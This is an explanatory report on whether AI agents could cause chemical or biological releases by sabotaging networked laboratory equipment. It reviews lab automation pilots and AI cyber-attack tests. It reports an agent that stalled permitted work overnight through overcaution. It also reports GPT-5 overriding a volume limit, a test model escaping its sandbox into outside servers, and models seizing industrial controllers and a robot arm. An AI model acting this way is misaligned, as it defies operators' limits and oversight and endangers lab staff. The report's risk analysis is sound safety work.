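# Could an AI agent cause a chemical or biological release by sabotaging networked laboratory equipment?

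## What would a release by sabotage involve?

Networked laboratory equipment is apparatus that people or programs can control through a computer network, such as pumps, heaters, robot arms and freezers. It often includes the building's fans, door locks and power supply. Software has controlled some of this equipment for decades, and laboratories have recently begun to let AI agents give the instructions. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. For example, an agent might read the morning's results, decide what to measure next and send the job to the instrument. A chatbot that only suggests an experiment to a chemist is not an agent.

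The worry is that an AI agent could put equipment into a state that releases a hazardous chemical or a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease). How serious this risk is depends a good deal on which systems the agent can reach, since many laboratory computers don't control anything that moves.

### The parts of a networked laboratory

Reed and Dunaway (2019), in *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future*, compare the modern laboratory to a "smart home", whose owner can adjust the thermostat, locks and refrigerator remotely. The comparison fits building systems better than bench equipment, which has several layers of software between a request and a moving part.

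*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes those layers in a working set-up at the University of Toronto. The lowest layer is the instrument, a machine that separates a liquid mixture and identifies its components by mass. A PC runs the manufacturer's control software for it, and a small companion program keeps the queue of jobs and a list of approved methods. A database stores the samples, measurements and analyses. The AI agent runs further from the instrument, on the laboratory's server. It can propose a measurement, but other software checks each proposal before the instrument runs.

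A laboratory with many machines also needs a scheduler, the program that decides which sample goes to which robot or instrument, and when. *Physical AI* (2026) describes InternLab, a platform for linking laboratories. Its scheduler makes these decisions based on the state of the sample, the time limits on the work, the instruments available and the rules for using them.

A building automation system consists of the computers and controllers that run a building's ventilation, air pressure, temperature, power and doors. It is a type of control system, which engineers also call operational technology. *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* (Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues, 2023) reports that most laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have a building automation system, and that the most sophisticated versions also run some of the functions that keep pathogens contained.

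Only some of these parts can move matter or air. Instruments and robots pump, heat and carry things, and whoever controls their computers can make them do so. The building automation system moves air. The scheduler and sample database move nothing themselves, but the scheduler determines what the robots carry and where, and both robots and people act on the database's records. A wrong record can lead a robot or a person to handle a hazardous sample as if it were harmless.

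The layers also differ in speed. *Physical AI* puts device control at milliseconds, experimental operations at seconds and scientific decisions at minutes to hours. AI agents mostly work at the slow end. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, gives a typical example. A scientist describes an experiment, an agent called AutoLabs translates it into instructions, and a robot mixes, heats, stirs and filters the samples. The agent requests a temperature, but a much simpler controller inside the machine controls the heating and stays within the limits its maker built in.

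### Sabotage, accident and release

Here, sabotage means that an AI agent's commands drive equipment into a harmful state, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The word normally implies intent, but an agent's intent is hard to establish and hardly matters to the physical outcome. A heater responds the same way to a temperature setting whether it came from a mistake, someone tricking the agent, a goal the agent was pursuing or a person's order. Motive still matters because it affects how often such commands arise and whether the agent tries again after a failure.

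A local accident is harm confined to the equipment, the room or the people in the building. A release is the escape of a hazardous chemical or pathogen from the equipment or room that should hold it, and it is off-site if the material leaves the building. A toxic vapour that escapes from a flask, sickens a technician and goes no further is both a release and a local accident. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) instead defines an accident as an inadvertent event that causes actual harm, so deliberate sabotage would fall outside its definition. Its broader term, "incident", covers any event that exposes staff to a biological agent or lets it into the environment, or that could have done so, even if nobody is harmed.

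Much of the harm an agent could do to a laboratory would not involve a release. The likely losses Reed and Dunaway list from an intrusion into networked equipment are mostly spoiled reagents and microbes in freezers, lost data, lost working time, and research animals that fall ill or die. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a similar range of possible results when an AI agent sends a wrong command in a laboratory: damaged equipment, wasted scarce materials or a safety hazard.

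An agent can gain control of laboratory equipment in two ways. It may have permission, because a laboratory installed it to run experiments. Such an agent needs no hacking skill, and what it can do depends on the limits its operators set and whether the software enforces them. Or it may break in, as an outsider would. This has already happened to ordinary computer systems. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reported that an OpenAI test model left its test environment in July 2026 and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident did not involve physical equipment such as pumps or fans. An agent that broke into a laboratory's systems would also have to work out what each device does and what each vessel contains, which an agent with permission may be able to look up in the sample database.

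An agent can be both an authorised user and an intruder. It might, for example, have permission to submit jobs to one instrument and then gain unauthorised access to the building's ventilation controls.

### The four links

For an agent to cause a release, four things have to be true together:

1. The agent reaches the equipment, by permission or by breaking in.
2. It sends a command that is harmful, given what the equipment holds at that moment.
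3. The barriers fail. These include software checks, people who notice, and interlocks (devices that block or stop an action when a safety condition is not met).
4. The material spreads out of the equipment or room, in a quantity or form that can hurt someone.

The chance of a release is the product of the four, with each one conditional on those before it:

P(release) = P(reach) × P(harmful command, given reach) × P(barriers fail, given both) × P(spread, given all three)

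If each of the four links had a probability of one in ten, a figure invented for illustration, the combined probability would be one in 10,000. If the agent had permission to run the equipment, the first link's probability would be 1, and the combined probability would rise to one in 1,000.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating each probability given the earlier links. A safety device's general failure rate cannot simply be multiplied in, because one event may disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An agent that has got into a control system may have reached the equipment and some of the barriers in the same step. Crawford and colleagues make the related point that the more of a laboratory's systems connect to a building automation system, the wider the possible consequences of a break-in. The failure rate of a barrier that network commands cannot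 change stays much closer to its general rate.

### An overheated water bath

In a hypothetical example, an experiment needs sample tubes kept at 37 °C in a water bath, a heated tank that holds them at a steady temperature. An agent with permission to run the bath requests 95 °C instead.

The first step succeeds because staff gave the agent access. If the software checks requests against an approved range, it rejects the command and shows an error message. Without that check, the bath warms up and the samples overheat. If the sample is harmless and in a closed tube, the only result is usually a ruined experiment.

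The thermostat might then stick, leaving the heater on. Many baths have a separate cut-out that switches the heater off above a set temperature, regardless of the network command. If the cut-out is broken too, the water boils away over some hours and the heating element burns out, perhaps scorching the bench or, at worst, starting a fire. The third link has then failed completely, but the result is a local accident rather than a release, because only steam has escaped.

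The equipment's contents limit the harm a release can do, and people usually decide what goes into it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments. Human staff built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and restocked its supplies, and its demonstrations handled only nucleic acids (DNA and its relatives), with no cells or animals. The quantities can also be tiny. Liu and colleagues' screen had 28 reactions of 0.2 mL each, less than 6 mL in total, or about a teaspoon.

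A real case from 2026 ended much like the water bath example. Google and the company Molecule.one had AI models plan 384 chemistry experiments, which a robotic laboratory then carried out. Two ingredients used in nearly all of them turned out to be incompatible. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither the chemists nor the AI system noticed beforehand. The reported result was a batch of failed reactions. With the error undetected, the outcome was apparently harmless because the two ingredients did nothing dangerous together.

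The amount released is a much better guide to harm for chemicals than for pathogens. A chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads, which limits the harm a few millilitres can do. A pathogen that passes between people can multiply after it escapes. The WHO manual measures this by the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak tends to die out if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1 it can grow from a single case, and the eventual harm then depends little on the amount that first escaped.

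### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that work with microbes in the United States, and in many other countries, describe their protective measures by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, says that level 1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and level 2 is for agents of moderate risk. Level 3 is for agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal infection. Level 4 is for agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection in the laboratory and cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories. From level 3 upwards, air must flow from the corridor into the laboratory, so building controls matter much more there than in a teaching laboratory. The US manual that defines the levels, CDC's *Biosafety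 in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, and WHO (2021) has moved away from matching each class of pathogen to a fixed level, in favour of assessing the particular work. The levels cover only biological hazards, so a level 1 laboratory may still contain dangerous solvents.

### Whether it has happened

News coverage up to the start of December 2026 contains no report of an AI agent causing a chemical or biological release, by sabotage or by mistake. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is "no public evidence" of an AI agent independently deploying a pathogen, but it is about biological weapons and does not cover chemicals or laboratory accidents.

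Since the Hugging Face intrusion, some security researchers have spoken of an "AI lab leak", but IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* explains that an AI agent, not a chemical or pathogen, escaped from a sealed test environment. In the autumn of 2026, a possible death from plague in Russia revived the older fear of laboratory leaks. The summary of that story in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* does not connect it with AI.

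A chemical cloud over a neighbourhood or a cluster of unexplained infections would be hard to hide, so the absence of reports is fair evidence that no AI agent has caused anything on that scale. It is weaker evidence about small events. Reed and Dunaway, writing in 2019, knew of no cyber intrusion that had spoiled samples or shut down equipment in US laboratories holding "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal control. But they added that even those laboratories had to report only loss, theft, release or exposure, and they knew of no duty on most other laboratories to report such intrusions to anyone. An AI agent could therefore have ruined a freezer, or caused a spill that one technician mopped up, without the public hearing of it.

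## Which laboratory equipment do AI agents already operate?

AI agents already operate many kinds of ordinary bench equipment, including robot pipettes, robot arms, heaters, microscopes, lasers and the instruments that measure results. In the best-documented cases, the agents have permission, the quantities are tiny, the materials are fairly harmless, and people still do much of the physical work. No agent in these cases controls a building's ventilation, doors or power.

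Software that chooses experiments is older than today's AI models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a history of the field, begins with Adam, a "robot scientist" that its designers first described in 2004. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Its successor Eve, from 2015, looked for drugs. Each robot did one kind of research, but a large language model (an AI model trained on text) can work with many kinds of machine because it can read manuals and write code. *AutoLabs*, a paper on a chemistry agent of the same name, describes an early example called Coscientist, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 model broke a chemical synthesis into steps, looked up the hardware's documentation and sent commands to liquid handlers (robots that measure out and move liquids) and to cloud laboratories (automated laboratories that customers instruct remotely).

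### The Model Hardware Standard

Most laboratory machines can't exchange data or commands because each maker writes its own control software. According to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, specialists typically need weeks or months to connect the machines in one laboratory. On 27 August 2026, the company released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to solve this problem, to selected laboratories and manufacturers. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*, Forlini (2026) describes the standard as the company's first venture into AI that operates physical machines. The standard also works with other companies' AI models.

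The first step is to write a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver breaks the device's abilities down into simple "read" functions, which fetch a value such as the current temperature, and "write" functions, which change one. The driver also makes the device visible on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without a specially written link.

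Next, the user describes the machine in plain language, including facts that used to be in a paper manual or an operator's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can type these notes themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver uses the notes to generate a reference file listing what the machine can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits.

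The limits therefore depend partly on what someone thought to write down. A maximum arm speed makes sense whatever the arm is carrying, but a safe temperature depends on what is in the tube, which a general description of a heater doesn't include.

The agent can then send instructions through the Model Context Protocol (a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools), typed commands, or code files. Code files matter most for unattended work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it had identified the pattern. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning by the model. A person can read such a script before using it, which is an advantage over an agent that improvises. But the script will quickly repeat any mistake it contains, with no agent watching.

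MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that has no programming interface, meaning no way for another program to send it commands. This excludes a hotplate with a knob or a hand-operated gas valve. However, *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the Italian software company noze, notes that a team at Carnegie Mellon University connected a plate reader (an instrument that measures many small samples at once) that had no such interface, only a window on a PC screen. The team wrote a driver for it, presumably one that worked the on-screen controls as a person would. An agent can probably learn to run any instrument that a PC can run.

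More equipment is likely to support the standard. Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, is adding support, and the robot-arm maker Universal Robots plans to do the same. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the safety limits work. Anthropic had published neither the specification nor a written security model when noze checked on 29 August 2026.

### Faults, bubbles and an overcautious agent

The Carnegie Mellon pilot includes the only published safety test of MHS that noze found. An agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, spread over three computers with incompatible software. The researchers then deliberately created six faults:

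- a missing plate (a plastic tray of small wells)
- a plate turned the wrong way round
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that could not be reached
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved, which is a good result, but the test was very small. The six weren't a random sample of everything that could go wrong, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of faults (at 95% confidence). All six also concerned the state of the equipment. None involved an agent requesting something dangerous while every machine was working normally, which is the case that matters most for sabotage.

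In the pilot at Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude tuned the speed at which a robot draws up liquids for a routine protein measurement. When the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip, Claude recovered unaided. But the protein solution was viscous and formed bubbles, which distort the volume drawn up and interfere with the sensors. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. It had treated a physical failure as a software bug. The researchers had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less, which it then did for the rest of the run.

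At Genentech, only a measurement was at risk. If a vessel held something toxic or reactive, an agent that responded to a physical fault by repeating the action could make the situation much worse without intending any harm.

At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an AI agent often stopped to ask for human approval before steps it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. The team said it preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough. The team also found that the agent could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. The agent's main product was a script that restores a laser's exact frequency. The script runs without the agent and succeeded in 695 of 700 trials.

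At Tetsuwan Scientific, which automates biology experiments, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices, found a centrifuge (a machine that spins samples), and messaged staff to propose spinning the tube gently. The proposal was sensible and the system asked before acting, but it found the centrifuge only because the machine was on the network. Unless it is restricted in some other way, an agent that can discover machines for itself isn't limited to the ones its operators had in mind when they set the task.

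These accounts come from Anthropic's partners and appeared with the launch, so they may well be a favourable selection. They report failures, which makes them more believable, but laboratories where MHS worked badly may still have been left out.

### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

The largest published campaign connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory in Boston belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work, which drew wide coverage in February 2026. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method takes the contents of broken-open *E. coli* bacteria, which can still build proteins, and adds DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The protein was a fluorescent one that researchers use as a standard test because its brightness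 shows how much was made.

Each of the 36,000 experiments described in press reports was a different recipe, which the robots usually made four times in drops of 20 microlitres, less than half the volume of a drop from an ordinary dropper. A full plate of 384 wells held less than 8 mL. The robots made 29,527 of the recipes in the six rounds that lowered the cost. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record.

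GPT-5 designed the recipes, interpreted the results and wrote laboratory notes, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that moved the machines. GPT-5 filled in a structured form, and a program checked each design against the available ingredients, the permitted volumes and the layout of the plate. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the check.

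People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests:

- They prepared the ingredients, loaded them and removed the finished plates.
- When early results varied too much, they changed several stock solutions and tested by hand whether the robots could dispense them accurately.
- Midway through, they switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract, so GPT-5 can't take all the credit for the lower cost.
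- They grew the bacteria in 5-litre vessels. The largest volumes of living material were in human hands.

GPT-5 also influenced what the staff loaded. It suggested so many new ingredients in its notes that the researchers asked it to rank them. They then bought those that were commercially available and put them within the robots' reach. These were ordinary biochemicals, and the arrangement was sensible. But it shows that restricting an agent to materials people supply is only a partial safeguard, because the agent can request more and busy staff may agree.

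Of the 480 plates in the six rounds, two had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to fit in more ingredients, so the mixtures exceeded their limit. The check had missed this, and the researchers corrected it afterwards. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* probably describes the same incident, reporting that GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water and that the technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway. In the other plate, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. Neither flaw could have hurt anyone. Two in 480 is a low rate, but the task was narrow, the form was designed to exclude bad answers, and the count includes only the errors that somebody found.

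### AutoDNA

Agents have more autonomy in the AutoDNA laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the system coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument and that a paper on the system appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. An earlier version of that paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system works.

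A user types a request in everyday language. One agent plans the experiment, with help from others that search the literature, suggest improvements and track the ingredients in stock. Another agent writes the code that operates the machines, a job that people did at Ginkgo. The last agent schedules and runs the code, checks the results and reports back to the planner, which decides whether to try again.

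The code-writing agent first turns each instrument's technical documents into a short list of functions with plain-language descriptions. For a machine that heats and cools small tubes, the list has two entries, one to set the temperature and one to start. The agent wrote working code when it had these descriptions, but when the researchers withheld them, it produced only a vague outline that no machine could run. Even a capable model therefore needs a usable description of the equipment to operate it. An agent with permission routinely gets one, and MHS would supply it for many more machines.

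The agents also made choices that nobody had specified. In a test for a genetic sequence, the code-writing agent worked out that the tubes should be closed during heating and had the robot arm close their lids. It also found that its program lacked a step and would have run the instruments on empty wells. When one experiment needed a heater that was in use, the system moved the job to another machine that could do the same thing. This flexibility is useful, but it makes it harder to predict which machine will do what.

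In the most demanding test, the system stored digital data in DNA and read it back. This took 11,382 equipment operations, and 中村 reports that the system recovered the data without error. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists three other applications: making DNA with enzymes, running several experiments at once, and identifying a cancer mutation.

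The two chores in that headline, restocking supplies and servicing the hardware, are real limits. 中村 adds that AutoDNA has been shown to carry out particular experiments in a prepared facility, not every kind of research. But Wu and colleagues designed it for non-specialists, who would be less likely to notice an unsafe plan.

Other groups are building similar systems. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes one in which agents read instrument status and start physical work directly. That system improved an enzyme over three rounds. Lin (2026), in *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai*, reports on a separate facility that opened in July 2026 and has completed trials in biomedicine, energy materials and formulation science. "Unmanned" means that the research itself needs no human operators.

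### The work left to people

Across these systems, people still buy and prepare materials, load and unload machines, and do the cleaning, repairs and restocking. In the GPT-5 work, they also set the range the agent could choose from. The manual work can put people at risk because someone loading a robot is standing beside it if something goes wrong.

Laboratory staff also notice when something goes wrong, a job that is harder to automate. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists common failures in biological experiments, including contamination, sample mix-ups and "silent failures", which trigger no alarm. A technician might see that a liquid has turned cloudy or smell a leaking solvent, but an agent has only the data from its cameras and sensors. These laboratories are commercially attractive partly because they can run overnight, when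 fewer people are around to notice a problem.

How long people will keep these jobs is uncertain. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect people to keep a lasting role alongside AI decision-making in laboratories, partly because biological production is complex and tightly regulated. Smith and colleagues expect autonomous work to replace a growing share of traditional laboratory work within a few years. They have an interest in that forecast because their employers sell AI models and laboratory automation. However, AutoDNA has already removed some of the human steps that the Ginkgo project kept.

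### How many laboratories are there?

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories differ widely. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to a podcast guest who put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred". It names only three main commercial services: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. It also cites a 2025 census by RAND, a US research institute, which found 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide. The essay argues that most of these are companies' internal platforms that outside scientists can't use.

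An agent with a stolen credit card also could not immediately open a cloud lab account and start running experiments. Emerald Cloud Lab's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each service has its own software for specifying experiments, and its staff work with customers to adapt procedures to the machines.

The essay is persuasive on whether strangers could use cloud laboratories to make pathogens. For sabotage, however, a private platform matters as much as a public one, because an agent that the company installed may already control it. RAND's broader count is therefore the more useful of the two here. That count dates from 2025, before Ginkgo launched its commercial service and MHS was released, so the number may be higher now.

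Even an up-to-date census of cloud laboratories would miss much of the equipment that AI agents can operate. The essay mentions liquid handlers that cost about $16,000, which a scientist can control with free software and an AI coding agent. At the University of Washington, according to noze, one doctoral student connected six instruments through MHS in less than a week. An agent can operate the machines in a laboratory like that, but nobody seems to have counted such set-ups.

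### What hazards are within reach?

Judging by their materials, most of the biological systems here would belong at biosafety level 1, or at level 2 where they handle human samples. Ginkgo's reactions contained an extract of a common laboratory strain of bacteria, and AutoDNA handled DNA and enzymes. Some automated laboratories do keep living cells. The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* describes one from 2022 that grew retinal cells for long periods without contaminating them. Such cells need careful feeding to survive and pose little threat to people.

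Chemistry work brings an agent closer to hazardous materials, because chemistry laboratories routinely use flammable solvents and toxic reagents. Research on energy materials, one of the fields at the unmanned Shanghai laboratory, can involve flammable liquids. The bottles that supply the robots also hold far more liquid than the wells the robots fill.

No public account describes an AI agent running a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4). Companies and universities are eager to publicise their autonomous laboratories, so a civilian example would probably be known by now, though a military or intelligence project might not be. Crawford and colleagues found that many high-containment laboratories have building automation, but this is conventional control software, not an AI agent.

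Cost helps to explain the gap. According to the forum essay, automation pays when a laboratory repeats a procedure thousands of times, whereas much work on altering viruses is made to order and involves few samples. But robots can't catch diseases, so the more dangerous a pathogen is, the stronger the safety case for having a machine handle it instead of a person.

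## Could an AI agent break into equipment it was not given?

An AI agent could probably break into equipment it was not given if the network is poorly defended. In tests during 2026, AI models worked their way through simulated company networks, and at an industrial test site they took over control equipment and moved a robot arm. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility, AI found a route towards the control system but couldn't log in. There seems to be no public report of an AI agent breaking into a laboratory's instruments or building controls, so this answer relies on evidence from human intruders in laboratories and from AI on other kinds of network.

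An intruder usually has to gain access to a computer in the organisation, often an ordinary office PC, then reach the part of the network that holds the control system, and then take control of a particular device. Attempts at the first stage are routine at research institutions. The security company Check Point, cited by Crawford and colleagues, counted an average of 1,605 attacks a week on each education or research organisation in 2021, up 75% on the year before. Most of these presumably failed, but an intruder needs only one successful attack to get into a first computer.

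### What did the hackers reach at Oxford?

The best-known intrusion into laboratory equipment took place in February 2021 at the University of Oxford's Division of Structural Biology, where scientists were studying the virus that causes COVID-19. Acharya, Francis and Satter reported for Reuters on 25 February that Alex Holden, founder of the security company Hold Security, had found screenshots from inside the laboratory's network on a poorly secured server where the hackers had left them. Holden said the hackers were Portuguese speakers in South America who wanted money. They had discussed payments and ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Oxford confirmed the hack, said it had contained the problem and reported no effect on clinical research.

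*Forbes* published the story first. Silicon UK's *Oxford University Confirms Hack Of Biology Lab Studying Covid-19* reports that the screenshots showed controls for "possible lab equipment", with the ability to adjust pumps and pressure. Becker's Hospital Review also used the word "possible". The screens displayed dates of 13 and 14 February. A university spokesperson confirmed that the hacked machines purified and prepared biochemical samples, such as proteins.

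Later accounts used firmer wording. A day after the Reuters report, WeLiveSecurity (2021) wrote that the criminals had apparently "gained access to lab equipment". In 2023, Crawford and colleagues wrote that the hackers had shown they could control pumps and pressure, and had disabled a pressure alarm.

The hackers could probably have run the pumps, because a person who has an instrument's control program open on a remote PC can usually press its buttons, although a picture of the control panel proves only that someone could see it. Oxford's statement about what the machines did also removes most of the doubt about whether the "possible lab equipment" was lab equipment. The claim about the alarm is weaker. Crawford and colleagues cite *Forbes* and the technology site ZDNet for their account, but neither Reuters nor Silicon UK's long summary of the *Forbes* story mentions an alarm. Even a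 screenshot showing that an alarm was off might not show who had turned it off.

The Oxford case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can reach laboratory instruments, but not that anyone has sabotaged one. Even a determined saboteur might not have done much harm there. Machines that purify proteins mostly pump salty water through a narrow column, so a wrong pressure setting would most likely cause a leak or spoil a sample.

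### Attacks that stopped laboratories working

Attackers have done far more damage to laboratories by disabling their computers. In 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program that spread indiscriminately between organisations, hit the drug company Merck. Crawford and colleagues report that it halted several essential operations for months, including the production of some vaccines, and cost an estimated $1.4 billion. US government stockpiles and other manufacturers met the demand for the HPV and hepatitis vaccines.

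In 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a UK pathology network that tests patients' samples. Gaulin's *Laboratory Automation Meets Cybersecurity* cites an industry report's figures of about $41.5 million in costs and more than 10,000 disrupted health appointments.

A third case occurred at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, a German research centre that produces intense X-rays for experiments. *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin* describes how intruders encrypted systems across the centre on the night of 14–15 June 2023. Staff discovered the attack early in the morning and shut down all IT services to limit the damage and preserve evidence. Some of the affected systems supported experiments. Keys and access cards for offices and experimental areas barely worked, if at all. For several weeks, people could coordinate only in person or by personal phone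 call.

Nothing in that account suggests that the intruders knew or cared what the experiments were. The attack presumably affected the experiments and the doors because both depended on the centre's ordinary IT. An AI agent could do the same without understanding the equipment. But in most laboratories, an intruder who can only stop a machine is much less dangerous than one who can choose its settings.

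The harm in all these cases was lost service, which partly reflects what the attackers wanted. Criminals can charge a ransom for locked files but earn nothing from a broken pump. Other attackers do target equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over the previous six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had disabled a UK gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions hackers in France who tampered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires. The French case is perhaps the most relevant to laboratories, which also depend on refrigeration.

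### Two simulated networks

None of this shows how far an AI model would get without a skilled hacker's help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried to measure that using two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.

The first range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network with about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The AI agent starts with no passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to laboratory equipment because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

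AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway through. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

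No model AISI had tried, including Mythos Preview and later OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed the Cooling Tower test. Both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps before reaching the industrial equipment, so their failure is weak evidence of whether they could operate a control system if they reached one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, so a laboratory that keeps a list of "safe" models by name could easily miss an improvement of this size.

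Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (at 95% confidence). But an intruder that can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83%. On a network with good monitoring, however, each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

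AISI's ranges lacked that monitoring. They had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and AISI did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. The networks were also small. AISI gave the models their initial access, so the tests skipped the foothold stage. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, and that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

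The tests also understate what the models can do, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model continue. The models are also improving quickly. AISI separately tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then came out well above that trend. Results from May 2026 are probably a poor guide to what the best models will be able to do by the end of the year.

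### Controllers and a robot arm in Virginia

On 6 October 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that also sells cyber security products, published a later test that used real industrial equipment. The company had built an isolated network in Chantilly, Virginia, to represent a manufacturing plant. It contained hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robot arm and the software operators use to supervise a plant. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) says that the company used two leading AI models, which it declined to name. The testers told the models which parts of the network to examine and gave them general directions, but no technical documents.

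The models met all eight goals that Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, mapped its limits of movement, took administrative control of it and moved it, all within minutes. A laboratory that relies on someone reading the security alerts in the morning would be too slow to stop an attack this fast.

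The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to take over the control room screens but changed the wrong version of the display. When nothing happened, it found the version in use and succeeded. The same model discovered that one supervisory computer already had working connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. From that computer, an intruder could send commands to the equipment and falsify what the operators saw, which would be a common-cause failure. However, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred that it could falsify readings. Booz Allen didn't show that a real operator would have believed the false readings.

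Firewalls (which block unapproved traffic between parts of a network), network separation and security software on individual computers slowed the models, flagged unusual activity or stopped particular actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way, but the test doesn't show how they would have done against staff actively trying to remove them from the network.

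The models also had to wait for human approval before each exploit (the use of a security flaw) and before any action that could move equipment, so no model completed an attack entirely alone. Booz Allen chose the goals and built the network, and according to Eurasia Review, nobody has independently replicated the work. The perfect score on eight goals shows that such attacks are possible, but very little about how often they would succeed elsewhere.

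In August, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) had made a stronger claim about autonomy, that one leading model can independently carry out every stage of an intrusion against a real network. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company tested 18 American and Chinese models, and that countermeasures designed to mislead AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95% in the company's tests. Booz Allen launched a product of that kind alongside the report, so it has a commercial interest in both findings. But the idea behind the product is reasonable, because an agent that explores a network quickly and follows whatever looks promising should be fairly easy to lead towards a decoy.

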